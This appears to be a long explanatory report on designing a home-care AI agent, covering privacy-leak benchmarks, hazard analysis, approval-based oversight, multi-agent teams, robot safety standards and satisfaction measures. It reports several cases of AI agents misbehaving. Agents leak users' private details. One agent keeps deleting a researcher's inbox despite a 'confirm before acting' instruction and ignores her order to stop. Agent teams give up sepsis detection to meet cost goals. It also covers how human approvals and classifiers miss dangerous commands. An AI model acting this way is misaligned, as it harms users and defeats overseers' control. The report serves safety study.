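These rates come from a stress test. The researchers worded instructions to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing, and kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked. Ordinary use would probably produce fewer leaks, so the differences between kinds of information are more useful than the overall rate. On average, agents leaked 17.1% of credit-card details and 29.4% of social security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. A home-care agent deals mostly with visits, habits and preferences, which agents seem to protect least.

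Small risks of a leak also add up over repeated tasks. When Guo and colleagues ran each task five times, the share that leaked at least once rose by 4 to 19 percentage points. Staab and colleagues found a similar effect with PrivacyBench, their set of 986 task sequences. Each sequence has four to eight tasks, with new emails and appointments arriving between them, and includes a hidden list of who may know each private fact. Without special protection, six models avoided leaks in 68.1% to 89.5% of individual tasks, but in only 13.0% to 52.9% of whole sequences. This drop is roughly what independent risks would produce. A model that avoids leaks in 89.5% of tasks, as the best one did, would get through six tasks without a leak about 51% of the time (0.895⁶). The home-care agent would send the daughter hundreds of messages a year, so even a small risk per message could lead to a leak.

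Conversations between agents that represent different people carry a similar risk. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) simulated such conversations for 4,410 combinations of two people and a task. Leakage was up to three times higher after six turns than after one. Models that passed on more of the necessary information also leaked more, and the researchers conclude that this link is structural in current agents.

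That conclusion seems too strong. They tested fairly small open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The agents in AgentCIScope completed nearly the same share of tasks, yet some leaked almost three times as often as others. *CI-Work* (2026), a benchmark of workplace tasks, found a correlation of only 0.40 between passing on essential information and leaking. More useful agents do tend to leak more, but some models and designs do much better than others.

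### Measuring privacy together with usefulness

Suppose testers give the home-care agent 200 tasks, with these invented results:

| | Leak | No leak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Completed** | 16 | 144 | 160 |
| **Not completed** | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| **Total** | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Three measures follow:

- **Completion:** 160 / 200 = 80%
- **Leakage:** 20 / 200 = 10%
- **Completion without a leak:** (160 − 16) / 200 = 72%

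An agent that refused every request would have a leakage rate of 0%, so a team that ranked agents by leakage alone would choose it over the one in the table, even though the refusing agent would never remind anyone to take a pill. A team that used the third measure, completion without a leak, would rank it last because it would score 0% there too.

The rate of completion without a leak can't be calculated from the completion and leakage rates alone. It would be 70% if all 20 leaks had occurred in completed tasks and 80% if none had. Testers therefore have to record both results for each task. In PrivacyBench, 85.6% to 92.3% of the unprotected agents' leaks occurred in tasks they completed, so a team that investigated only failed tasks would miss most of the leaks.

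For some tasks, refusing is the right result. If the daughter asks who visited and her mother has not agreed to tell her, the agent completes the task by declining politely. Testers need to decide beforehand when the agent should refuse, or they will count a correct refusal as a failure.

The combined measure also treats a leaked diagnosis and a leaked tea preference alike, so the team should report serious leaks separately. Its accuracy also depends on how well leaks are detected. AgentLeak's automatic detector wrongly flagged 4.8% of clean passages in a validation test. At that rate, a home-care agent that never leaked would appear to leak in about 24 of 500 conversations, far above the invented limit of 0.6%. A person would have to review the flagged conversations and a sample of the others, because the detector also misses some leaks.

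### Which protections work, and what they cost

El Yagoubi and colleagues measured how several protections affected leaks in final outputs and in internal channels (shared memory and messages between agents). They tested the internal filter, a prototype, separately on 120 scenarios.

| Protection | Place | Leaks without it | Leaks with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to protect privacy | Final outputs | 48% | 19% |
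| | Internal channels | 31% | 29% |
| Filter on final outputs | Final outputs | 48% | 1% |
| | Internal channels | 31% | 31% |
| Filter on internal channels | Internal channels | 31.5% | 2.4% |

The internal filter masked every field that the receiving component was not supposed to have. Task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents needed the shared data. When the researchers prevented agents from sharing any sensitive data, success dropped to between 35% and 65%. A home-care company could probably accept a loss of about five percentage points if a person handled the failed tasks, but not if the failures included missed-dose alerts.

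Privacy instructions had even less effect in PrivacyBench. When Staab and colleagues told three models to preserve the user's privacy, the share of tasks without a leak changed by at most 3.2 percentage points, and it fell for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The PrivacyFlow defence makes the agent plan before it acts. The planner lists the information it intends to share, where it came from and why it was collected. It then estimates what each recipient already knows and could infer. Depending on the result, it approves, revises or blocks the plan, or consults the user. A separate instance of the model carries out the approved plan.

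PrivacyFlow reduced the number of tasks with leaks by 53% to 80%, depending on the model. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, it took 3.9 times as long and used 2.9 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process. The average task score fell by 3 to 19 percentage points across the six models.

The benefit was much smaller on a strict measure, the share of sequences in which the model leaked nothing and fully completed every task. That share rose from 46.1% to 54.0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash but fell from 26.8% to 19.2% for GPT-5.4. Many of Gemini's new failures came from plans that left out details the task needed. PrivacyFlow also doesn't force the executing model to follow the plan, so it would work better with a guard that blocks any information the plan did not authorise.

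Consulting the user improved the scores further, with GPT-5.4 avoiding leaks and achieving at least half the possible task score in 98.2% of sequences, up from 69.9%. But it consulted the user in 89.4% of tasks. Part of the gain also came from the scoring, because the researchers counted a disclosure as acceptable once the user had approved it. Another language model played the user and accepted most proposals, so the score does not measure how a real client would respond to so many questions.

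### When the norms are disputed or missing

All these methods assume that somebody knows which information flows are appropriate. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) calls contextual integrity "a distant ideal", partly because social norms are hard to define. Agents make this harder. If the client mentions her friend to the agent, it is unclear whether she has told anyone. *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* raises the possibility that AI systems might function like observers, able to interpret what they learn. If so, the agent is a recipient of the information, and there is no settled custom for what it may do with what she tells it in confidence.

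Some experts at the workshop that Jenkins and colleagues describe wanted to discard contextual integrity, because agents act in settings that do not yet have well-defined norms. Others thought the basic idea was still sound and only its application had to change.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu's account supports the second group, because the theory includes a procedure for judging new flows. People compare the new flow with the established ones it replaces, then examine it at three levels: who gains and loses, how it affects wider values such as fairness, and whether it serves the purposes of its context.

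The automatic message that the client had company reassures her daughter but gives the client less control over when to share the news. Previously, the daughter heard about visits when her mother chose to mention them. In terms of wider values, the message leaves the mother some freedom if she can switch it off without explaining why. Home care is supposed to help her live independently, so the message would defeat that purpose if she stopped inviting friends because of it. The procedure supports a message she can switch off, but it doesn't settle how to weigh the daughter's gain against her mother's loss, and another designer could reach a different conclusion.

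Disputed norms also do not explain most of the leaks in current tests. Guo and colleagues kept a private detail in their benchmark only if a language model judged the disclosure inappropriate from three points of view, including that of someone fairly unconcerned about privacy. They also checked each case against a privacy law or regulation. These checks removed many of the hard cases, but agents still leaked private details. The evidence would be stronger if real people had made the judgments, because one model's judgments in three roles may not be independent.

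Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, who reviewed nine earlier studies, have a different criticism of such tests. They argue that researchers often ask an easier question, such as whether sensitive data leaked or whether a disclosure was legal, instead of whether the information flow was appropriate. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate the person's privacy. A benchmark that only counts leaks also misses flows that should have happened. If the agent doesn't tell the nurse about a missed heart pill, it leaks nothing but still violates the norms of care.

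A designer working for one household has an easier task than a researcher studying a whole society's norms, because the designer can ask the people involved. But their answers may change once they have lived with the agent. Jenkins and colleagues point out that agents help shape the norms they are supposed to follow. If the company turned on a full visit log by default, families might come to expect one, and a survey a few years later would record that expectation as a norm. The team should ask the client and her daughter what they consider appropriate before the agent arrives, and keep their answers to compare with later ones.

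## Designing and measuring for safety

A household can tell the designer which information flows it finds appropriate, but it probably can't foresee every way the client might miss a pill or take one twice. Safety engineers therefore start from the harm and work back to the actions that could cause it.

### From losses to unsafe actions

Accidents can happen even when every part works as its makers intended. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes cars that disabled themselves if they moved while not running. On a moving ferry they all disabled themselves, though no part had failed, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

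The handbook teaches systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks for such problems in the way people, software and machines control one another. It has four steps:

1. List the losses that stakeholders want to prevent, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who directs whom and what feedback they receive.
3. Find the control actions that could lead to a hazard.
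4. Work out why each of those unsafe actions might happen.

A loss can involve anything stakeholders value, including private information. A hazard is a state of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. For example, the engineers of a nuclear plant can't control the wind, so they treat a release of radioactive material as the hazard.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapt the hazard analysis method STPA to language-model agents. They begin with direct and indirect stakeholders, as value sensitive design does, then restate each stakeholder's values as losses. For an agent that manages a calendar, the user's privacy becomes "private information leaks", and the other attendees' wish for timely news becomes "they hear about a change too late". A team that has already listed its stakeholders' values can therefore start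 the hazard analysis from that list.

This analysis of the medication reminder is invented. One loss is harm to the client's health from missed or doubled doses. Two hazards could lead to it. In the first, a dose is overdue and nobody who can help knows. In the second, the agent prompts the client to take a dose she has already had. A broken speaker is only one possible cause of the first hazard. The handbook advises against listing causes this early, because doing so narrows the analysis and makes other causes easy to overlook.

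In Thomas's *STPA Introduction* (2020), control and authority run down from managers and human operators to automated controllers and the physical process. The hierarchy is less clear in the home, where the agent prompts the client but she also has authority over the agent, and the nurse sets the schedule they both follow.

An action can be unsafe because the controller omits it, takes it in the wrong situation, or takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order. An action that continues for a while can also be unsafe because it stops too soon or goes on too long.

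| Action | Omitted | Wrong situation | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Remind the client** | She has forgotten a dose that is due | She has already taken the dose, and takes another | The nurse has moved the dose, but the reminder comes at the old time | The reminders stop when she says "in a minute" |
| **Alert the nurse** | A dose is overdue and the client has not confirmed it | The client has taken her pill, and after several false alarms the nurse stops reading alerts | The alert arrives when it is too late to take the dose safely | The agent stops trying once it has sent a message, although nobody has answered |

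The handover between the agent and the nurse needs particular care. According to the handbook, controllers that act on the same process in parallel can respond quickly, but each may make wrong assumptions about what the other is doing. Suppose the nurse gives the client her evening pill at five o'clock because the client is going out. If the nurse doesn't record it, the agent will prompt the client to take the same pill at eight. The agent may also treat a problem as solved once an alert has been delivered, while the nurse assumes that the daughter has called.

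Both scenarios lead to requirements. The nurse must record any dose she gives before she leaves. The agent must stay responsible for following up an alert until a named person accepts it, and must try the on-call nurse if nobody accepts within ten minutes (an invented figure). A "delivered" message does not count as acceptance.

In STPA, analysts consider the worst case, so they list an unsafe action even if a safeguard already exists. This makes the list thorough, but it doesn't show how often those actions will happen.

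### Safeguards and what they cost

Doshi and colleagues sort an agent's actions into four groups. Software outside the agent blocks some, requires others, allows a third group without asking, and sends the rest to a person for confirmation. The home-care company might block changes to a dose, require an alert after a missed one, allow ordinary reminders, and ask the nurse before cancelling her visit. Doshi and colleagues tested the idea only on a small formal model, but the division is useful because it lets people focus on the doubtful cases.

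Limiting an agent's permissions is the most dependable of these measures, since an agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't have. But it also makes the agent less useful and gives someone more work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes running the company's coding agent in isolation as "safe but high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring. If the home-care agent can't change the schedule, it can't correct an obvious typing error on a Saturday night, so the care company needs a person on call who can.

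Reversible actions leave time to notice a mistake. The agent can rebook a visit it wrongly cancelled, perhaps for another day, but nobody can take back a swallowed pill. Designers can sometimes make an action more reversible by delaying it. For instance, the agent could hold each cancellation for an hour (an invented figure) before releasing the nurse's time, although this would keep another client waiting for the slot.

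Requiring an agent to confirm before acting works only if software enforces the requirement. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

A safe fallback is what the system does when it can no longer work normally. Many machines can just stop, but a reminder system that stops can cause the missed doses it was meant to prevent. The home-care device therefore needs a plain alarm that works without the internet or the language model. But its copy of the schedule may be out of date, which could lead the client to take a dose twice. After a day without contact (another invented figure), the alarm could prompt her to ring the nurse before taking anything. This is safer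 than relying on a schedule that may be old, but it is a nuisance during a long outage.

### Keeping people in control

The safeguards also depend on what people can see and do. Coactive design, which the robotics researcher Matthew Johnson and colleagues developed for people and machines that depend on each other's work, has three requirements:

- **Observability:** each party can see the relevant parts of the other's state and knowledge. The nurse can tell whether the agent has reached the client today.
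- **Predictability:** each party acts regularly enough for the other to plan around it. The daughter knows that an alert will come two hours after a missed dose, not sometimes after one hour and sometimes after five.
- **Directability:** each party can influence what the other does. The nurse can stop the reminders while the client is in hospital, and the agent can ask the nurse to call.

*Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 106 papers, recommends putting consistent behaviour ahead of accuracy, because people can adapt to systematic errors but not to random ones. This advice goes too far for missed-dose alerts, where any error may be serious. It makes more sense for estimates such as visiting times, which the nurse can correct if the agent always makes them ten minutes too early.

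Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, recommend coactive design as one way to help people and agents understand each other. Their broader concern is that an autonomous system may cause harm for which nobody is properly responsible. They build on two conditions from earlier philosophical work. The system must respond to the moral reasons that matter in the situation, and its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person with a proper moral and technical understanding of it. From these they derive four properties that engineers can work towards:

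1. **A defined moral domain.** The designers specify the situations in which the system should operate as well as those in which it can. The home-care agent could probably persuade a reluctant client to take a pill, but the team might decide that it should not try.
2. **Compatible representations.** People and agents have matching pictures of the task, their roles and each other's limits. The nurse and the agent must agree on what "taken" means, since to the agent it means only that somebody pressed a button.
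3. **Ability and authority that match responsibility.** Nobody should be responsible for what they have no authority to control, or have authority over what they are unable to control.
4. **Links between actions and people.** Those who make morally important decisions about the system know that they are responsible for them, and an investigator can trace any outcome back to the decisions behind it.

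Under the third property, a company can't make the daughter responsible for missed doses by having her accept the terms of use, though this arrangement is common. She can't respond during a flight and has no authority to change her mother's medicine. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues object to using people as scapegoats in this way. They also hold that only humans can be responsible, so an entry reading "the agent decided" doesn't satisfy the fourth property.

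The paper illustrates the properties with examples from automated driving and hiring. It describes moral limits as the hardest to enforce, partly because people disagree about them. The properties work well as questions for a design review, but they don't specify how much ability or understanding is enough.

### When human approval works

The most common safeguard for agents is asking a person to approve each serious step. Recent studies suggest that this often protects people less than they think, even though it seems to satisfy directability.

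Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet, went beyond the assigned tasks. People who decided on every action approved 96 of 238 excessive ones, or 40%, and spent about eight seconds on each decision. Almost everyone approved a harmless one, calling the airport to confirm a flight. Without that action, the approval rate was still 32%.

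Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. This group stopped about 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions, mainly because its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. It is unclear why they approved so many. The groups were also not fully randomised, because Yan recruited some people specifically for the standing rules. Participants in every group felt well in control, so users' sense of control is a poor measure of their actual control.

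An agent's request often leaves out what a person needs to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

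Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of request on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The action, the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
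| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the missing facts. The summary seems to have helped further, but after adjustment its advantage over the full log was 7.9 points, with an interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Even with the best design, people still let through about a quarter of the unsafe actions, although half the requests were unsafe, which should have made them more suspicious than in ordinary life. The summary also relies on software that tracks where each file's contents came from. That software detected 89.2% of violations in a separate test, and a reviewer would get no useful warning about the rest.

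*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found the same two problems outside the laboratory. Among 290 reports about agents and users' files, problems with human review contributed to 105. In 80 of the 105, people had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 of the 105, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

People get worse at catching dangerous actions as they review more permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. This doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably safe. Tests with commands known to be dangerous are more informative. According to the blog Hyrax, human testers in Anthropic's comparison caught 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%, while an automated classifier caught 89%. The testers blocked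 about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

These results support automatic review for routine coding commands, although they come from a company that benefits when its agent runs without interruption. A classifier that catches 89% of dangerous commands also misses about one in nine. The results do not show that a classifier could replace the nurse, who knows things about the client that are not in any log.

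Users also rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Hyrax infers that people read plans carefully and approve individual requests by reflex. That may be true, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with, and they may reject one because it is clumsy rather than dangerous.

Better displays alone do not ensure that people catch an agent's errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which reports three user studies, found that people missed errors in long lists of an agent's steps. A redesigned display made them more confident, especially when they were wrong. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate computers. The method had more effect on how many problematic actions users encountered than on how well they corrected them. Preventing most bad requests therefore seems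 better than training people to catch them.

For the home-care agent, this means sending the nurse few requests and including the consequence in each one. In an example with invented times, the agent would ask "Move the evening pill from 8 p.m. to 10 p.m.? The next dose will then follow after 10 hours instead of 12" rather than "Approve schedule change?" The nurse has the knowledge and authority to answer, and can do so before the agent acts.

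The agent should not conclude from ten approvals that it no longer needs to ask. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a lasting preference. They recommend that systems make clear whether an action is reversible and let people reject one action without rejecting the whole approach. To check whether nurses still read the requests, the company could occasionally include a wrong one that its software would block anyway, provided the nurses know it does this.

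### Responsibility in teams of agents

Dividing work among several agents can weaken safety even when no person is involved. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine on the same programming jobs. In the team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers. Every agent in a team ran on the same model.

In one job, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them to meet the first goal. Even if it discharged everyone else, the average cost would be $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore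 had to choose between the goals.

Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught 59 percentage points less of the sepsis cases than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how safe a team will be from the model's general ability or from tests of one agent.

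The main explanation appears to be diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Each programmer could finish its own module correctly without anyone checking the whole program. Compared with single agents, teams less often ran the finished sepsis program on real data, less often noticed that it missed patients, and less often tried to fix it when they did notice. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap but only 16% of the news gap, where the result was also uncertain. Both figures are based on associations and don't establish cause, because the researchers did not control which agents ran tests.

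Having agents review each other's work did not consistently improve safety, even when the reviewers' instructions emphasised it. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the whole system did not consistently help either, and neither did requiring programmers to report concerns to the manager. The table gives the average gain in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points, across the five models.

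| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (uncertain) | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (uncertain) |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead was a programmer whom the manager made responsible for the finished system's safety and authorized to change any file. The manager wrote the document before dividing the work, and it set out the safety requirements for the whole system. Only the lead and the document together worked fairly reliably, and even they closed just part of the gap for one model on the news job. The document did not make agents test more. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made them more cautious in their own modules, which would explain why it complements the lead.

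In ten further tasks, the agents wrote business proposals, some for unethical projects such as evading sanctions. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored worse on ethics than a single agent, but adding an independent ethics lead raised their scores above the single agent's.

The experiments used only Anthropic's models, and in the programming jobs safety could improve only if the business goal suffered. They don't show that a safety lead makes a team more competent, but they support giving one member both the duty to check the whole result and the power to correct it. In the home-care system, one component might schedule doses, another send messages, and a third keep records. The team should assign one of them to check that each dose ends in a confirmation or an accepted alert, and let it make the others try again. The head of clinical safety would still be responsible if that component failed.

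### Distances, speeds and forces

If the home-care agent had a robotic arm, some of its safety requirements would be physical. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, shows how to make such requirements measurable. Its 2025 revision incorporates ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that share a workspace with people. Personal care robots have a separate standard, ISO 13482, but the reasoning in ISO 10218 is useful in homes as well as factories.

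One method keeps the robot far enough away that it can stop before a person reaches it. In simplified form, the minimum distance is:

*S* = *v*ₕ(*t*ᵣ + *t*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*t*ᵣ + *B* + *C*

Here *v*ₕ is the person's speed towards the robot, *v*ᵣ is the robot's speed towards the person, *t*ᵣ is the time the robot takes to react, *t*ₛ is the time it then takes to stop, *B* is its braking distance, and *C* is an allowance for reaching hands and measurement errors. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, designers usually assume 1.6 metres per second.

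Suppose a robot moves at 0.5 metres per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds, and then takes 0.3 seconds and 8 centimetres to stop. It needs 0.64 + 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.77 metres, plus the allowance. Most of this is the 0.64 metres the person walks while the robot reacts and stops, so a quicker stop would help more than a slightly lower speed.

The other method permits contact but limits its force and pressure, with different limits for different parts of the body. ISO/TS 15066 allows a robot to press on a trapped hand with up to 140 newtons, but on a face with only 65. Robots usually have to move slowly to stay within such limits, so they get less done. A robot that meets every limit can still hand the client the wrong pill, so the physical limits supplement the hazard analysis.

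### How much a clean test proves

The calculation behind the 300 staged doses in the safety requirement also works for other numbers of runs. If *n* independent runs produce no failures, the 95% upper bound is the failure rate *p* at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 runs without a failure, the bound is about 1%. The client takes 730 doses a year, so this result is still compatible with about seven missed reminders a year. The true number could be zero, but the test can't show that. To bring the bound down to one missed reminder a year, the team would need nearly 2,200 runs without a failure.

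The evidence is weaker when runs are not independent. If the team stages 30 doses in each of ten homes, and something about the home, such as its wiring, fully determines whether the reminder works, the team has only ten independent results, and the formula's upper bound rises to 26%.

A second safeguard can make serious failures much rarer. If the reminder fails for 1% of doses, and the missed-dose alert independently fails 1% of the time, both fail for one dose in 10,000, or about once in 14 years for one client. A company with 1,000 clients would still see about 73 such failures a year.

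The assumption that failures are independent is often wrong. The *STPA Handbook* describes an aircraft whose ventilation system was supposed to remove smoke if a battery malfunctioned, but the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered the system. The battery's manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, yet two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. In the home, a reminder and an alert that both rely on the same internet connection would fail together.

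The hazard analysis can help the team choose which cases to test. If the nurse gives a dose early on 2% of occasions (an invented figure), 300 runs on ordinary days would include only about six early doses. The team could instead stage 300 early doses and check whether the agent ever prompts the client to take a second dose. If it never does, the upper bound is a wrong prompt after 1% of early doses. With roughly 15 early doses a year, that is about one wrong prompt in seven years. This figure depends on the 2% estimate and on the nurse recording early doses as reliably at work as in the test.

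## Designing for user satisfaction without flattering the user

An agent that never prompts the client to take a second dose can still be tiresome to live with, so designers also ask whether people are satisfied with an agent. But people can be satisfied with an agent that serves them badly. The client may be pleased with an agent that tells her a missed pill doesn't matter, even though her welfare suffers. She may like one that quietly makes her decisions for her, even though this reduces her autonomy. She may also highly rate an agent that says it has booked a visit when it hasn't.

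### Whether satisfaction is a value of its own

Satisfaction often matters only as a means to something else. A satisfied client keeps the agent switched on, so the missed-dose alerts keep working. Her satisfaction can also be evidence, though weak, that the agent serves her well. The economist Amartya Sen objected to measuring welfare by satisfaction because people in lasting hardship often learn to be content with little. Similarly, a client who has had poor care for years may be delighted with a mediocre agent.

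Satisfaction arguably still matters in itself. The client hears roughly 730 reminders a year, and if each one irritates her, she is worse off even if her health is perfect. She also has to live with the agent, so a designer who ignores her complaints because her pill counts look good is treating her as a patient to manage.

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. He thought most of us would refuse to plug in, because we want to do things, not only feel that we are doing them. Contentment seems to be worth much less when it rests on a false belief, such as the belief that someone has booked a visit when nobody has.

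By these arguments, complaints count for more than praise. A client's unhappiness gives the team a reason to change the agent even when everything else is going well, but her satisfaction doesn't excuse missing a dose or sharing something she said in confidence.

### Seven qualities of a good collaboration

A designer also needs to know what makes an agent good to work with. *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations* (Cila, 2022) starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of joint activity, in which people commit to the activity, respond to each other's intentions and actions, and support each other's part in it. Their plans must also fit together without deception. If two flatmates agree to clean with ecological products and one secretly adds bleach to the bucket, they are not really cleaning together. By the same standard, an agent that hides what it is doing is not collaborating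 with the user, even if the user is satisfied.

Cila derives seven qualities from this account and from research on agents and robots:

- **Code of conduct:** People can see the agent's intentions and rules before they rely on it. For example, they know what a household assistant will do if a mother-in-law asks where her daughter-in-law is.
- **Task delegation:** The agent's tasks add to people's skills instead of replacing them, and draw on machine strengths such as endless patience.
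- **Autonomy and control:** People can change how much the agent does alone. One agent that chose electricity tariffs let households switch between suggestions, partial automation and full automation.
- **Intelligibility:** People understand the agent well enough not to over- or underestimate it. Users of the tariff agent thought its predictions were cleverer than they were, even though its home page explained the method.
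- **Common ground:** The person and the agent each know the other's current state and intentions.
- **Offering help:** The agent chooses a good moment and a tactful form. In one study, people found robots more considerate and less controlling when they used phrases like "I think".
- **Requesting help:** The agent asks in a way that people are willing to answer, and shows how uncertain it is.

Offering help is especially hard to get right. In a laboratory task with objects, people preferred a robot that helped whenever it could. But in a study of voice assistants at home, even the same person wanted different things in different situations. Participants liked the idea of an assistant starting a game with a boy who was waiting for dinner, but not of one speaking up while his parents were making up after a fight. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, a 2025 paper on unrequested help, contrasts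 a chatbot that answers a request with one that pops up and says "let me help you with this".

The table turns two of the qualities into requirements for the home-care agent. All its figures are invented.

| | Autonomy and control | Offering help |
|---|---|---|
| **Norm** | The client decides how much the agent does without asking her | Offers of help should be useful and should not intrude |
| **Requirement** | For each kind of task, the client can choose "only when I ask", "suggest" or "go ahead", and the agent obeys a new choice from its next action | The agent makes at most two unrequested offers a day and none during a visit. If she declines the same offer twice, it drops that offer for 30 days |
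| **Indicator** | Share of actions that match her current choice | Share of offers within these limits, and share of staged difficulties in which the agent offers help |
| **Threshold** | More than 99% | More than 99% for the limits, and more than 80% for the staged difficulties |

The staged difficulties are necessary because an agent could stay within the limits by never offering help. Reminders and missed-dose alerts have their own rules, so neither requirement applies to them.

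Cila's framework doesn't settle whether the daughter may change these settings too. Bratman deliberately limited his account to pairs of people with no structure of authority between them, and Cila mostly considers one person with one agent. In home care, three people share the agent, and the nurse has authority over the medicine.

### Asking people and watching what they do

The simplest measure of satisfaction is a questionnaire. In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026), people explored a data dashboard with an agent called SpotMe, then rated the agent on separate seven-point scales for usefulness, timing, the amount of unrequested help, enjoyment, control and trust. Separate ratings are more informative than one overall score, because a user who gives an agent four out of seven may find its reminders useless or may only wish they came later.

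Ratings of an agent's manner are hard to interpret if the agent also makes mistakes. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) describes a study design in which participants read logs of a simulated week where the agent always gets the task right. In some logs, it keeps making suggestions after the user has told it to go ahead, or goes ahead when the user wanted to approve first. Participants rate their trust after days 2, 4 and 7, so researchers can see whether small annoyances add up.

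Behaviour is a second kind of evidence. A team can count how often people correct the agent, interrupt it or give up on it. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *'Here, Let Me Help'*, watched 30 people use a web agent for 12 shopping, travel and information-seeking tasks on live websites. They distinguish explicit interventions, where the user halts or overrides the agent, from implicit ones, where the user guides it or prepares the page without stopping it. A log that records only presses of the stop button would miss the implicit kind. If the client moves her pill box next to the speaker before each reminder, she is working around a problem she may never report.

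### Fitting satisfaction to success and costs

Questionnaires take time, so a team may want to predict satisfaction from things it can count. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed a way to do this for spoken dialogue agents, such as those that answer questions about train times. Users carry out set tasks with the agent and rate their satisfaction. Researchers then measure how far each conversation succeeded and what it cost the user, for instance in the number of utterances spent repairing misunderstandings. Finally, a regression finds the weights that best predict the ratings:

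Performance = *α* · N(*κ*) − Σ *w*ᵢ · N(*c*ᵢ)

Here *κ* is task success, each *c*ᵢ is a cost, and *α* and the *w*ᵢ are the weights. The function N puts everything on the same scale by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Success is corrected for lucky guesses:

*κ* = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of details, such as the departure city, that were correct, and P(E) is the share expected to be correct by chance. If P(A) is 79.5% and P(E) is 7.9%, *κ* is about 0.78.

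Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with made-up data for 16 users, eight using agent A and eight using agent B. Agent A checks each detail with a separate question, while agent B confirms one detail while asking for the next.

| Average | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| **Satisfaction (lowest 1, highest 6)** | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| **Task success (*κ*)** | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| **Repair utterances** | 27 | 10.1 |

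The regression gives success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78. Agent A is 0.24 standard deviations above the overall average on success and 0.69 above it on repairs, and agent B is the same distances below. Their scores are therefore:

- **Agent A:** 0.40 × 0.24 − 0.78 × 0.69 = −0.44
- **Agent B:** 0.40 × (−0.24) − 0.78 × (−0.69) = 0.44

Agent B scores higher although it gets more details wrong. That may be reasonable for train times, but it would be a poor way to choose an agent that reschedules a heart pill, where one wrong detail matters more than a dozen tedious questions. Users can also be satisfied with a wrong answer until they discover the error. A home-care team could avoid this by first requiring a minimum level of success, then using the formula only to choose among the agents that reach it.

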